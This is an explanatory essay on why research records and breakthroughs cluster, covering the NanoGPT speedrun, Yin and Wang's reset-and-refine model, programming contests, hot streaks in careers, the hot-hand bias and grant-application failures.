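The changes were mostly small. One mixed a little of the preceding token into the model's representation of each token, which the attention operation had been doing with more computation. Another updated some of the weights only every other step. Two removed parts of the model, and several moved data between the chips more efficiently. None of these depended on an earlier discovery like Muon, and most could probably have appeared months earlier if someone had tried them.

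In a later analysis, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied that each 1 percent cut in training time took about 16 hours of work. An AI model's estimates of the effort behind recent entries gave a similar figure. At that rate, the burst of 11 records in September 2025, which cut the time by 13 percent, would have taken about 220 hours, or less than six weeks of full-time work for one person.

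METR also found that the effort behind each success had stayed roughly stable since January 2025. If that is right, bursts of records on this track mostly reflect people putting in more hours. METR considers the stability somewhat surprising, since improvements should take more effort as contestants use up the easy ones, and it calls the AI model's estimates very speculative. Two interviews are also weak evidence for a claim about dozens of people. Still, together with the change of track in spring and the newcomers in autumn, this evidence makes uneven effort the best-supported explanation for the bursts of 2025.

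Confirming this would take a count of attempts, which the record table lacks. Nobody knows how many ideas the contestants tested and dropped, or how many people tried and never set a record. The number of attempts could be very large, given the 10,000 runs by Prime Intellect's agents on the side track. A single record can also contain several successes. Record 20 combined five changes from six contributors, and its date shows only when they published them together.

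### Shallow changes and deep ones

To see what kinds of ideas produced the records, METR used Claude Code to help classify them by how far they were from obvious:

| Depth | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Muon |
| Deep | A novel idea or a non-obvious use of one from another area | Storing extra information for pairs of neighboring tokens |
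| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Increasing the batch size in three phases |
| Shallow | Using a library or tuning a setting | Upgrading PyTorch |

Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. Because these factors multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed only the remaining factor of about 1.5. By this count, most of the speedup came from a long series of modest changes.

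The count probably undervalues brilliant ideas, though, because it credits each one only with the record that introduced it. The record that introduced Muon made training 1.26 times as fast. Including the two records that improved Muon later in October 2024 raises the speedup to about 1.6 times, and contestants were still refining Muon a year later. Others have since used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The classification also counts FlexAttention as a fairly shallow contribution because the contestant mainly had to switch to it. The PyTorch developers did a lot of skilled work to build it, but they did so outside the contest.

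METR also sorted the records by where the idea came from. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software made training 6.7 times as fast, ideas they adapted made it 3.0 times as fast, and ideas they invented made it 1.6 times as fast. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon's, came from an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones. The early contestants were largely catching up with published research.

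A new contest that starts from an old model can collect within months improvements that a field accumulated over many years. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) compares the contest's results with the original GPT-2 and finds that the computation needed has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2019. The first burst, a near-ninefold speedup in late 2024, was real for the contestants, but the wider field had been making many of those gains gradually.

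It is also uncertain how far the gains carry over to larger models. In an early test, Jordan and colleagues scaled up the October 2024 recipe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times the usual size. Training it to match the largest GPT-2 on a benchmark cost $233 in computing, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. Gundlach finds similar overall gains on the contest's two tracks but suspects that some improvements work only at one size.

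### From 2.3 minutes to 6.7 seconds

Contestants kept setting records quickly after October 2025. Record 78 came in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds, making 37 records in roughly four to five months, or about one every four days. A forecaster using the average gap since 2024 would have expected 10 to 12 records. Using the average since late August 2025 would have given about 27 to 33, which is much closer, but the same method had failed completely in January 2025, when the burst was about to end.

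Records came more often, but the improvements stayed about the same size. Records 22 to 41 cut the time by an average of 1.2 percent each, and records 42 to 78 by 1.3 percent. AI systems played a small part. METR lists four records credited jointly to an AI agent and a person, all of them shallow or moderate. *Aster* (2026) describes one in which an agent sped up the code that runs on the chips, cutting the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds after eight iterations. Another agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

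In July 2026, METR described progress over the previous year as fairly regular. This was one of its reasons for using the contest to compare the cost of human and AI research, since occasional breakthroughs after months of effort would make that comparison much harder. By late October the record was 39.9 seconds, less than half the March record.

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) then reported a training time of 6.7 seconds. The method uses n-grams, short sequences of consecutive tokens, to retrieve hints for the model. It made training six times as fast in one step, more than the 5.4-fold speedup from all the earlier records since the start of 2025 combined. At 16 hours of work for each 1 percent speedup, a sixfold speedup would have taken about 2,800 hours.

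## Why one record tends to follow another

Hours of work explain much of the clustering in the NanoGPT speedrun, but without a count of failed attempts, the dates can't show whether one record made the next more likely. Yin and Wang's data, which do count attempts, cover nine domains:

| Domain | Source | Tasks | Attempts | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | Reaxys | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
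| Structural biology | Protein Data Bank | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| AI | Papers with Code | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Computational biomedicine | DREAM contests | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Data science | Kaggle contests | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| Data science | TopCoder contests | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
| Theoretical computer science | MATLAB contests | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
| Motor racing | Formula 1 | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
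| Wheel building | Experiments | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests, accounts for 85 percent of the attempts. AI research accounts for 0.15 percent, so the overall results mostly reflect other kinds of problems.

Three patterns appeared in every domain. Waiting times were heavy-tailed, with very long waits much more common than under a Poisson process. The number of records grew faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts, but more slowly than the number of attempts. And the longer it had been since the last record, the longer the next one tended to take. A recent record was therefore a sign that another was likely soon. In the long run, though, the number of records was hard to predict, because it varied between searches far more than it would under a Poisson process.

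### Records among random draws

Some of this would happen even if nobody learned from earlier attempts. Suppose each attempt gets an independent random score from the same distribution. The first attempt is a record by definition. The second has a 1/2 chance of beating the first, and the third has a 1/3 chance of beating both. In general, attempt n is a record with probability 1/n, because each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best. As *A record-driven growth process* (2008) explains, this is true for any distribution of scores, since only their order matters.

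The expected number of records in n attempts is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about ln n + 0.58. *Extremes and Records* (2019) describes this growth as very slow. A thousand attempts give 7.5 records on average, and a million give only 14.4.

The waits between records are also long. After n attempts, none of the next w attempts sets a record if the best of all n + w attempts is among the first n. The probability of this is n/(n + w), or 1/(1 + w/n). After 100 attempts, there is an even chance that the next 100 will bring no record, and a 10 percent chance that the next 900 will bring none. With a constant success rate and the same median wait, 900 failures in a row would happen only about once in 500 cases. *Records in a changing world* describes the same pattern backwards in time. If we know when one record came, the previous one is about equally likely to have come at any earlier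 attempt.

Heavy-tailed waits alone are therefore not evidence that records cause further records. In this baseline, the probability of a wait of exactly w attempts falls roughly as 1/w² for long waits. Yin and Wang use the same slope as a visual guide for their data.

The baseline does not reproduce the other two patterns. Random draws produce too few records, and those records are independent of each other. Attempt 101 has a 1 in 101 chance of being a record whether or not attempt 100 was one. In the data, however, a new record was more likely after a recent one.

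### Resets and refinements

In Yin and Wang's explanation, a solution has several components, each with its own score. The components of a recipe for training an AI model might be the optimizer, architecture and data. The solution's performance is a weighted sum of the component scores.

People can search for a better solution in two ways. A radical attempt draws new random scores for all components. An incremental attempt redraws the score of one component of the best solution so far and keeps the others. Incremental attempts work on the same component until one sets a record, then move on to another.

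The example below uses three equally weighted components and invented draws to show how this produces bursts. Each score is a random number between 0 and 100, so a new draw has a 30 percent chance of beating a score of 70.

| Attempt | Change | A | B | C | Total | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First solution | 40 | 70 | 20 | 130 | Yes |
| 2 | New A | 30 | 70 | 20 | 120 | No |
| 3 | New A | 90 | 70 | 20 | 180 | Yes |
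| 4 | New B | 90 | 55 | 20 | 165 | No |
| 5 | New B | 90 | 85 | 20 | 195 | Yes |
| 6 | New C | 90 | 85 | 60 | 235 | Yes |
| 7–14 | New A, eight times | below 90 | 85 | 60 | below 235 | No |
| 15 | Everything new | 97 | 45 | 96 | 238 | Yes |
| 16 | New B | 97 | 80 | 96 | 273 | Yes |

The records at attempts 3, 5 and 6 come close together because each success moves the search to a component that nobody has improved yet. C still had its first score of 20, so attempt 6 had an 80 percent chance of success. Then the search returned to A, where a new draw had only a 10 percent chance of beating 90. Eight straight failures at those odds happen 43 percent of the time.

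Starting over was even harder, because three new draws add up to more than 235 less than 5 percent of the time. But the new solution at attempt 15 had a weak component, B, and fixing it took one attempt. So a radical success that only slightly beats the old record can still make the next record much easier to reach.

The waiting time on a new component follows from the same argument as the baseline. If the current score is itself a random draw, the chance that w new draws all fail to beat it is 1/(w + 1). If Q draws have already failed, the chance that the next w also fail is (Q + 1)/(Q + 1 + w), or roughly 1/(1 + w/Q). Radical attempts roughly follow the baseline, in which the wait depends on the total number of attempts, n. There is no record until one of the two approaches succeeds, so we multiply the two chances of failure:

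P(W ≥ w) ≈ 1/(1 + w/n) · 1/(1 + w/Q).

Here W is the waiting time and Q is the number of attempts since the last record. The formula doesn't contain the share of attempts that are radical. Doubling that share doubles both the number of new radical attempts and the number of old ones to beat. This is why Yin and Wang's main predictions hold for very different mixtures of radical and incremental work.

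Suppose a search has made 1,000 attempts. If the last record came 10 attempts ago, the formula gives about a 50 percent chance of another record within the next 10 attempts. If it came 200 attempts ago, the chance is about 6 percent. The baseline gives 1 percent in both cases.

The formula also gives the rate at which records accumulate. Right after a record, Q is about 1, and the average wait for the next one is about ln n attempts. Roughly one attempt in ln n is then a record, and the total number of records grows in proportion to n/ln n. Going from a thousand attempts to a million only halves the rate of new records, whereas in the baseline it falls a thousandfold.

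This calculation assumes there is always another component nobody has worked on. If the number of components is fixed, they all eventually have high scores and the easy gains run out. That is closer to what happened in the agents' research logs, where successes became less frequent and smaller. The n/ln n growth is therefore more plausible for a field that keeps finding new parts to improve than for an agent tuning one short script.

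### Tweaks and leaps in the MATLAB contests

The MATLAB contests, in which people wrote programs for hard computational problems, show the mechanism more directly because they preserved the code of both successful and failed entries. In most of the contests, people could copy and edit each other's programs for most of the week. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) compared about 41,000 entries with the leading entry at the time. About 2,400 of them, or 6 percent, took the lead. That is about 126 records per contest, whereas independent random draws would have produced about eight.

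Most new leaders were close copies of the previous leader with small changes, which Miu and colleagues call tweaks. They call entries that differed greatly from the leader leaps. There were two to three times as many tweaks as leaps among all entries, and 16 times as many among entries that took the lead, so a tweak was five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. But the average successful leap improved the score about eleven times as much as the average successful tweak.

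The contests also had long periods of stagnation and sudden large jumps, much as the model predicts. After the first day or two, a very different program rarely beat the leading one, because the leading program had benefited from many people's work. Radical attempts become less successful in the model for the same reason.

Real leaps reused a lot of old work, however. Successful ones contained lines of code from 36 earlier sources on average, whereas a radical attempt in the model keeps nothing. The model also can't combine the best parts of two solutions. These simplifications probably make large advances look more like lucky draws than they are.

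### The effect of seeing the best solution

If incremental attempts produce most records, hiding the best solution should slow progress, because only its owner can refine it. Yin and Wang tested this prediction in the MATLAB contests. The early contests showed everyone all the code from the start, while the later ones hid it for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases over the same interval. Within the later contests, records also came faster once the code became visible. Records usually slow down over time, so timing alone does not easily explain this increase.

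The contests' rules make it harder to tell how much of the effect came from seeing the code. *MATLAB Programming Contest* (Poh, 2005), an announcement of the May 2005 contest, describes three stages. In darkness, contestants could see neither code nor scores. In twilight they could see only the scores, and in daylight they could see both. Not knowing what score they had to beat may itself have reduced the number of records during darkness. Comparing twilight with daylight would better test the effect of seeing the code.

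A randomised experiment also supports the prediction. In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) assigned 733 people to three groups that worked for two weeks on a program for comparing genetic sequences. One group could see every submission immediately, another could see only the scores, and a mixed group got access to the code in the second week.

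| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted something | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

The open group reached the highest score with less than a third of the closed group's submissions. Almost all its active members studied other people's code, looking at an average of 34 submissions each. The open group's scores rose together and stayed close to the best one, while the closed group's scores moved up and down independently. This looks a lot like people refining a shared best solution.

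Openness also had drawbacks. People in the open group worked fewer hours, perhaps partly because half of the prize money went to those whose earlier code the winners had used. They also tried fewer approaches, which could seriously hurt progress on a problem where the early favorite doesn't work. Boudreau and Lakhani ran each version only once and warn against assuming that open groups generally do better. The experiment also measured scores rather than the number of records, so it supports the mechanism but not the factor of 2.3.

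Yin and Wang's other test compared people within closed data-science contests, where the current record holder can refine the best solution and everyone else has to beat it without seeing it. As the model predicts, record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while the rate for everyone else fell roughly as 1/n. Skill might also explain the difference, since the record holder is probably better than the average contestant. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, by Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020), found that people in programming contests worked in different ways, and that those who switched between copying and innovating drove most of the progress. Skill could even explain why the gap widens, because a record holder late in a contest has beaten more people than an early one. A stronger test would compare the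 same person's success rate shortly before and shortly after taking the lead.

Yin and Wang suggest that the same effects apply to AI companies. They expect advances to accumulate faster where companies publish model weights or code, and outsiders to depend on rarer leaps where companies keep these private. Their tests on programmers make this plausible, but they haven't tested it on AI companies.

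### Easy tasks, hard tasks and apparent contagion

Events are contagious if one makes another more likely. Statisticians call it apparent contagion when events cluster for some other reason, usually because some people or places have a higher rate than others. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, studied the same problem in employment. People who worked in the past are more likely to work in the future, either because working changed them or their circumstances, or because they were always more likely to work.

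Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball means that the event happens. If everyone has an identical urn and puts each ball back, past draws don't help predict future ones. If some people's urns contain more red balls, those who drew red before are more likely to draw it again, even though their draws don't change what is in the urn. There is real contagion only if drawing a red ball causes more red balls to be added. Finally, someone may occasionally replace part of the contents at random. Recent draws then predict future ones better than old draws do, but they still don't affect them.

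One record can tend to follow another because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose half the tasks in a dataset are easy, with a 1 in 5 chance of a record on every attempt, and the other half are hard, with a 1 in 50 chance. If we pick a task at random and its last attempt was a record, there is a 91 percent chance that the task is easy, and the next attempt has an 18 percent chance of a record. If the last 20 attempts all failed, the task is almost certainly hard, and the chance is only 2.3 percent. A record is therefore about eight times as likely after a record as after 20 failures, even though records have no effect on later attempts.

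*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000; first published in 1963) describes this pattern in aircraft data. In a fleet's pooled records, an air-conditioning system seemed less likely to fail the longer it had run since its last failure. Each plane's own failures fitted a constant rate, but some planes had more failures than others. *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (2026) describes a similar problem in epidemics. A simple infection can seem to spread by a more complicated process if we average over groups that differ in ways we can't observe, such as how well their buildings are ventilated.

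Pooling can even reproduce part of Yin and Wang's formula. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) discusses a calculation by Pierre-Simon Laplace in which the chance of success is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After Q failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(Q + 2), and the chance of at least w more failures is about 1/(1 + w/Q), which is about one half when w = Q. The wait on a single component follows the same formula. Pooled waits would follow it too if tasks had constant success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. As Ord emphasises, a long wait in such cases changes our beliefs about the success rate but not the rate itself.

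The reset-and-refine model involves both kinds of contagion. A record makes the next attempt more likely to succeed because the search moves to a fresh component. Each failure during a dry spell is more evidence that the current component was hard from the start, but doesn't make it any harder.

To separate the two explanations, we have to look within individual tasks. The time since a task's last record should help predict the next one under the model, but not if the task has a constant success rate. We also have to make the comparison after the same number of attempts, because in any search that slows down, early records have short gaps on both sides and late records have long ones. This would create a correlation between successive gaps even if the attempts were independent random draws.

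Heckman recommends a similar approach, using each person's own history and allowing everyone a different baseline rate. In his data on married women's employment, failing to allow properly for these differences greatly exaggerated the effect of past work. Some effect remained among women past their childbearing years even after he accounted for the differences. Research records could easily follow one another for both reasons, because baseline rates differ and because one record makes another more likely.

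Even a correlation within one task wouldn't prove that one record causes another, because the task's success rate could change for outside reasons. For example, the speedrun had a burst of records in autumn 2025, when new people joined. Several records in a week were a good sign that more would follow, since the newcomers were still at work, but the earlier records may not have caused the later ones.

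Yin and Wang report the correlation between past and future waits for each domain, but a single domain can contain many tasks, such as Kaggle's 2,067 contests. The correlation shows that a recent record is useful for prediction, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks also produces such a correlation. The large variation in the number of records is weak evidence for the same reason.

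The growth in the number of records is more robust to differences between tasks. The 1/n rule holds for any distribution of scores, so pooling tasks that follow it still gives logarithmic growth. Pooling tasks with constant success rates gives growth in proportion to n. Neither mixture produces the intermediate growth pattern. The comparison of closed and open phases is also robust to these differences because it is made within each contest.

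### Unpublished failures and short records

The AI data have a further problem, which is that they leave out unpublished failures. Suppose 1,000 attempts at a task are independent random draws, which gives 7.5 records on average. If researchers publish every record but only one in 50 failures, the public list will have about 27 methods, the average for the AI tasks. A list of 27 random draws should contain only 3.9 records on average, so 7.5 looks like much faster growth than the baseline predicts. It is close to the 8.2 from n/ln n. Selective publication can therefore produce the model's growth rate even if nobody built on anyone else's work.

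Selective publication can also make one record seem to trigger the next. If researchers publish many failures on one benchmark and almost none on another, the second will look like an easy task with frequent records. The wait between records will also be much shorter when counted in published methods than in experiments actually run.

This objection weakens the AI results but not the contest results, because the contest data include submissions that didn't set a record. Missing papers can't explain why the MATLAB contests had 126 records each when eight were expected. But even the contest data leave out ideas that people tested privately and never submitted.

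The exact shape of the distribution of waiting times is also uncertain. In a power law, the probability of a wait is proportional to its length raised to a fixed negative power. Checking for one requires waits that range from short to extremely long, because other skewed distributions look almost the same over a narrow range. The AI data average 27 methods per task, so they contain few waits longer than a couple of dozen attempts. That is enough to show that waits are uneven, but not that the pattern continues to waits of hundreds or thousands of attempts. Kaggle and Formula 1, with thousands of attempts per task, provide much better evidence for a heavy tail.

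The shape matters because other mechanisms produce similar patterns. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random step up or down. *Records in Fractal Stochastic Processes* (2017) explains that records in a random walk cluster, because right after a record, the next step has a 1 in 2 chance of setting another. After n steps, the number of records grows roughly as the square root of n, which is faster than ln n and slower than n. Waits between records are heavy-tailed, and a long stretch without a record predicts a longer wait for the next one, since the walk has probably drifted far below its best value. So a random walk produces all three patterns without resets, components or refinement.

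The three patterns can't establish Yin and Wang's mechanism unless we also know the rates accurately, because a random walk produces the same patterns. A random walk is a poor description of research, since people can go back to the best solution after a failure, but the rates are needed to rule it out. For example, a random walk of 1,000 steps has about 36 records, while n/ln n gives 145, before multiplying by a constant that depends on how the search works.

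The complete logs of AI agents could help settle this. In the 900-trial Parameter Golf search by Ning and colleagues, the agents found 16 improvements in the first 200 trials. If the total had then grown in proportion to n/ln n, it would have reached about 56 by the end. Square-root growth would have given 34, and the random-draw baseline would have added only one or two to the first 16. The actual total was 36. This is only one search on one narrow task, but it fits the finding that the number of records grows faster than ln n and slower than n. It also suggests that easy gains can run out sooner than they do in the model.

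## Productive streaks in the work of researchers and teams

Careers last decades and cover many problems, whereas contest records and agents' logs follow one problem for days or months. Career records can therefore show whether a person does better work in some periods than in others. In *Hot streaks in artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2018), Liu, Wang and colleagues studied 20,040 scientists, 6,233 film directors and 3,480 artists. They judged papers by citations in the first ten years, films by IMDb ratings, and artworks by auction prices.

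### Hits close together

Liu and colleagues found that each of a person's three best works was equally likely to fall anywhere in the career, but that the three tended to fall close together. To compare this with chance, they shuffled the order of the works in each career and measured the distances between the top three again. According to Kellogg Insight's *When You're Hot, You're Hot* (2018), a person's two best works were roughly 50 percent more likely to come back to back than expected by chance. Long runs of works above the person's own median were also more common in the real careers than in the shuffled ones.

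This test compares each career only with itself, so differences in talent between researchers can't produce the clustering. But in the contest data, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could make it look as if one record makes another more likely.

The effect is smaller than Dashun Wang, one of the researchers, makes it sound when he tells Kellogg Insight that a person's second- and third-best works are "just around the corner" from the best. In a career of 50 papers, the two best would be consecutive 4 percent of the time by chance, and a 50 percent increase raises that to 6 percent. Even if the same increase applied to the five papers on either side of the best, the second-best would still fall outside that range about 70 percent of the time.

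### A temporary rise in quality

Without streaks, the impact of each work (for papers, the logarithm of the citation count) would be a random draw around a level that stays the same for the whole career. In the streak model, the level jumps at a random point in the career, stays higher for a few years, and drops back. This one change was enough to reproduce both how close together the best works came and the long runs.

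*Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (Higashide, Miura and colleagues, 2024) simulates a version in which the level rises by one standard deviation during the streak. If 5 percent of a scientist's ordinary papers are good enough to count as hits, 26 percent of the papers in the streak are too. A scientist who writes 50 papers, ten of them in the streak, then averages two hits from the 40 ordinary papers and 2.6 from the streak. The paper after a hit has about a 16 percent chance of also being a hit, compared with 9 percent for a paper picked at random.

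In this model, a hit is a sign that the scientist may be in the good period, but it does not cause later hits. The model resembles Heckman's example of an urn whose contents someone occasionally changes.

Liu and colleagues fitted the model to each career, allowing up to three streaks:

| | Artists | Directors | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one streak | 91% | 82% | 90% |
| Exactly one, among people with a streak | 64% | 80% | 68% |
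| Most common length | 5.7 years | 5.2 years | 3.7 years |
| Median share of the career | 17% | 23% | 20% |

People did not produce more works during a streak than in a period starting at a random point. In the NanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, extra hours of work seem to explain most of the bursts of 2025. But a published paper is already a partial success, so scientists may have run many more experiments per paper during their streaks without their publication lists showing it.

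The researchers also tested models in which the level rises or falls gradually, and others in which each work's impact depends on the one before. For example, a sudden rise with a slow decline would tend to put the biggest hit before the others. In the real careers, the order of a person's top hits was random, and only the flat, temporary rise matched this among the shapes tested. This is some evidence against the idea that each success directly improves the next work, although the study does not identify what causes the rise.

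### The basketball dispute

Researchers have made serious mistakes in studying streaks before. Basketball players and fans have long believed in the "hot hand", a period in which a player is more likely than usual to score. In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had 26 college players take up to 100 shots each, from a distance at which they would make about half. The players hit 49 percent of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45 percent after three or more misses. The difference was not statistically significant, and the three psychologists concluded that the hot hand was an illusion.

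Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that this test was biased against finding streaks. Their simplest example is a fair coin tossed three times. For each possible sequence, we look only at the tosses that come right after a head and note what share of them are heads:

| Sequence | Tosses right after a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
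| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The six shares average 5/12, although the coin has a 1/2 chance of heads on every toss. The middle column contains eight tosses, four of them heads, so pooling them would give the correct 1/2. The average of the shares is too low because it gives HHH, which contributes two heads, the same weight as THT, which contributes one tail.

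*Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips* (2015), a critique of press coverage of the argument, objects to these unweighted averages. But the 1985 test also used an unweighted average, calculating a difference for each player and giving every player equal weight.

For a player who takes 100 shots and always has a 50 percent chance of hitting, the expected difference between the two hit rates is −8 percentage points. A small positive difference was therefore evidence for streaks. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this bias using each player's number of shots and overall accuracy, which raised the average difference from 3 to 13 points. The corrected difference was positive for 19 of the 25 players for whom they could calculate it. The standard error is 4.7 points, so the true average could plausibly be from 4 to 22. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019) examines how much such shooting experiments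 can establish.

The same mistake is easy to make with a research log. Suppose an agent has three successes in 30 experiments, in random order. The success rate among experiments right after a success will then average 2/29, or 6.9 percent, instead of 10 percent. Someone who expected 10 percent might conclude that one success makes another less likely. Shuffling the log many times and calculating the same rate each time gives a fair comparison for the real log, because any bias affects the shuffled logs too.

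### Smoothing, luck and fame

The career studies compared real careers with shuffled ones, so their finding that hits cluster also avoids the error in the basketball research. Higashide and colleagues reproduced the finding with a different database.

The evidence that 90 percent of scientists have a streak is much weaker. Before fitting the model, the 2018 study smoothed each career with a moving average over 10 percent of the person's works or five works, whichever was more. A single very successful paper raises the average for the whole window, so it can look like a streak about as long as the window. Higashide and colleagues found that the detected streaks got longer as they widened the window. Without smoothing, they found a streak in only about 30 percent of scientists, though they tested just 500 people and don't consider this a complete replication.

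Their own definition of a streak requires at least three of five consecutive papers to be in the top 10 percent of the person's work. By that standard, 35 percent of 100,000 scientists had one. Some of those streaks must be luck, since a career of 60 papers in random order has about a one in six chance of containing one, and longer careers have a higher chance. The streaks were also more common early and late in careers than in the middle, whereas the 2018 study found that they start at random points in a career.

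Both studies cover only people with long careers. A scientist who had no early success and left research after five years would not appear in either.

Fame could also create clusters of highly cited papers. Mazloumian, Eom and colleagues (2011), in *How Citation Boosts Promote Scientific Paradigm Shifts and Nobel Prizes*, found that when famous scientists published landmark papers, their earlier papers were cited more often too. When citations are counted for ten years after publication, a paper published two years before the landmark has eight years left to benefit, while one published nine years before has only one. Highly cited papers could therefore cluster around a breakthrough even if the other papers were no better than the scientist's usual work.

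Fame does not seem to be the whole explanation, however. It should help papers published after the breakthrough more than those published before, because the later papers benefit for all ten years. But in the 2018 data, a person's second-best work was equally likely to come before or after the best. Attention may still spread between papers on the same topic, whichever came first, because later researchers cite them together, so three hits in a row could be one good idea counted three times. This matters a lot for AI forecasts because three successful papers about one training method may amount to a single improvement in the models.

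### Variety followed by focus

The 2018 study gave no way to tell when a streak was likely to begin. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) looked for signs by measuring how varied people's work was before and during their streaks. It used neural networks to sort artworks by style and films by plot and cast. It sorted scientists' papers into topics by grouping those that cite the same earlier work.

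Their measure of variety is the entropy of the topics, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)/ln n,

where n is the number of works and p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares that belong to each topic. If all the works are on one topic, H is 0. If each is on a different topic, H is 1. Five papers split 2, 1, 1 and 1 among four topics give 0.83, while a split of 4 and 1 gives 0.31. The chemist John Fenn had an H of 0.55 before his streak and 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on electrospray ionisation, the work that won him a Nobel Prize in 2002.

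On average, people's work was more varied before a streak and more focused during it than would be expected from randomly chosen starting points in the same careers. When a varied period led directly into a focused one, a streak was more likely than usual to begin at the switch, by 20.5 percent for artists, 13.8 percent for directors and 19.2 percent for scientists. Streaks were less likely than usual when variety was not followed by focus, or when focus was not preceded by variety.

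These are relative increases. If a streak had a 1 in 20 chance of starting at a given time, a 19.2 percent increase would raise it to about 1 in 17. Liu and colleagues call the effect modest. A forecaster who saw a researcher narrow their interests would have only slightly more reason to expect a streak.

Cause and effect are also unclear. Trying many topics may help people find a good one to develop, which would resemble the resets and refinements in Yin and Wang's model. But success may also lead to focus, because a scientist whose first paper on a new topic does well has a reason to write more about it. The topic that scientists settled on was usually neither their most recent nor their most cited one. This suggests that they weren't simply choosing topics on which their early work had been well received, but it isn't conclusive.

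### Shrinking gaps between failures

While streak studies begin with successes, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) followed repeated failures in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* to see whether anything distinguished people who eventually succeeded from those who didn't. Their largest dataset contains all 776,721 applications that 139,091 scientists submitted for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health between 1985 and 2015.

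Long runs of rejected applications were more common than they would be if every application had the same chance of success, in which case their frequency would fall exponentially with length. This was true even though applications improved over a run of failures, which should have made long runs rarer still.

The researchers explain this with a model in which an application has many parts, such as a budget and preliminary data. For each part, the applicant either writes a new version or reuses the best one from the last k applications. If the best version has a score of x, between 0 and 1, the probability of rewriting it is (1 − x)^α. The applicant therefore tends to reuse good parts, which improves the next application and saves time.

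Whether this continues depends on k, the number of past applications the applicant looks back at. A good version of a part is lost if the applicant happens to rewrite that part k times in a row. Improvement continues only if k is above 1/α. With α = 0.6, for example, this threshold is about 1.7, so someone who looks back at only one application soon stops improving, while someone who looks back at two keeps getting better and faster. Ning and colleagues prevented some AI agents from seeing earlier results, which resembles the extreme case of k = 0, and those agents found far fewer improvements.

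The grant data fit the prediction about speed. The gaps between failed applications became shorter for scientists who eventually won a grant, but not for those who did not apply again for at least five years after their last failure. The two groups had similar first scores and similar numbers of failures, but they differed measurably by the second failure.

The timing of the first three failures predicted the outcome with an AUC of nearly 0.7. Given a random eventual winner and a random non-winner, the prediction ranked the winner higher about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The evidence on quality is less clear this early. Eventual winners improved between their first and second applications, but the p-value was 0.09, above the usual 5 percent threshold.

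Shorter gaps between applications may accompany success without causing it. An applicant whose proposal narrowly missed needs less time to fix it and is more likely to win next time. Some people in the unsuccessful group may have stopped applying because they changed jobs. The long runs of failures could also arise partly because some applicants always had a lower chance of winning than others.

In AI research, the gaps between attempts would be informative only where the researchers decide how long an attempt takes. An autoresearch agent starts a new experiment about every five minutes whether or not it is making progress. A team that spends weeks preparing each large training run might well show the pattern, but Yin and colleagues tested it on grant applicants, start-up founders and terrorist groups, none of which work much like an AI laboratory.

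### Ordering risky work

How a researcher organises a project can also affect how long they go without results. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine learning researcher Steinhardt (2018) describes making little progress for over a year and then completing a project every four months on average. The main change was to stop doing the easy parts of a project first. Steinhardt had often finished those, then found that the hard part was impossible and had to throw most of the work away.

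The advice is to start with the parts that would reveal failure fastest. If a task succeeds with probability p and takes time T, and failures can appear at any moment with equal likelihood, then e^(−λT) = p. The failure rate is therefore

λ = ln(1/p)/T,

and the task with the highest rate should come first. One of Steinhardt's examples has a long calculation that takes 12 hours and works 90 percent of the time, and an unfamiliar task that takes two hours and works 65 percent of the time. Their rates are 0.009 and 0.215 per hour, so the unfamiliar task should clearly come first.

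The order of the tasks can make a large difference even if the ideas are no better. Both parts must succeed, so 58.5 percent of such projects work in either order. Suppose failures become apparent only at the end of a task, and the researcher starts a new project of the same kind whenever one fails. Each successful project then takes an average of 24 hours if the researcher does the calculation first, and 17 if the unfamiliar task comes first. Starting with the unfamiliar task therefore shortens the dry spell in hours, but the researcher still needs an average of 1.7 projects per success.

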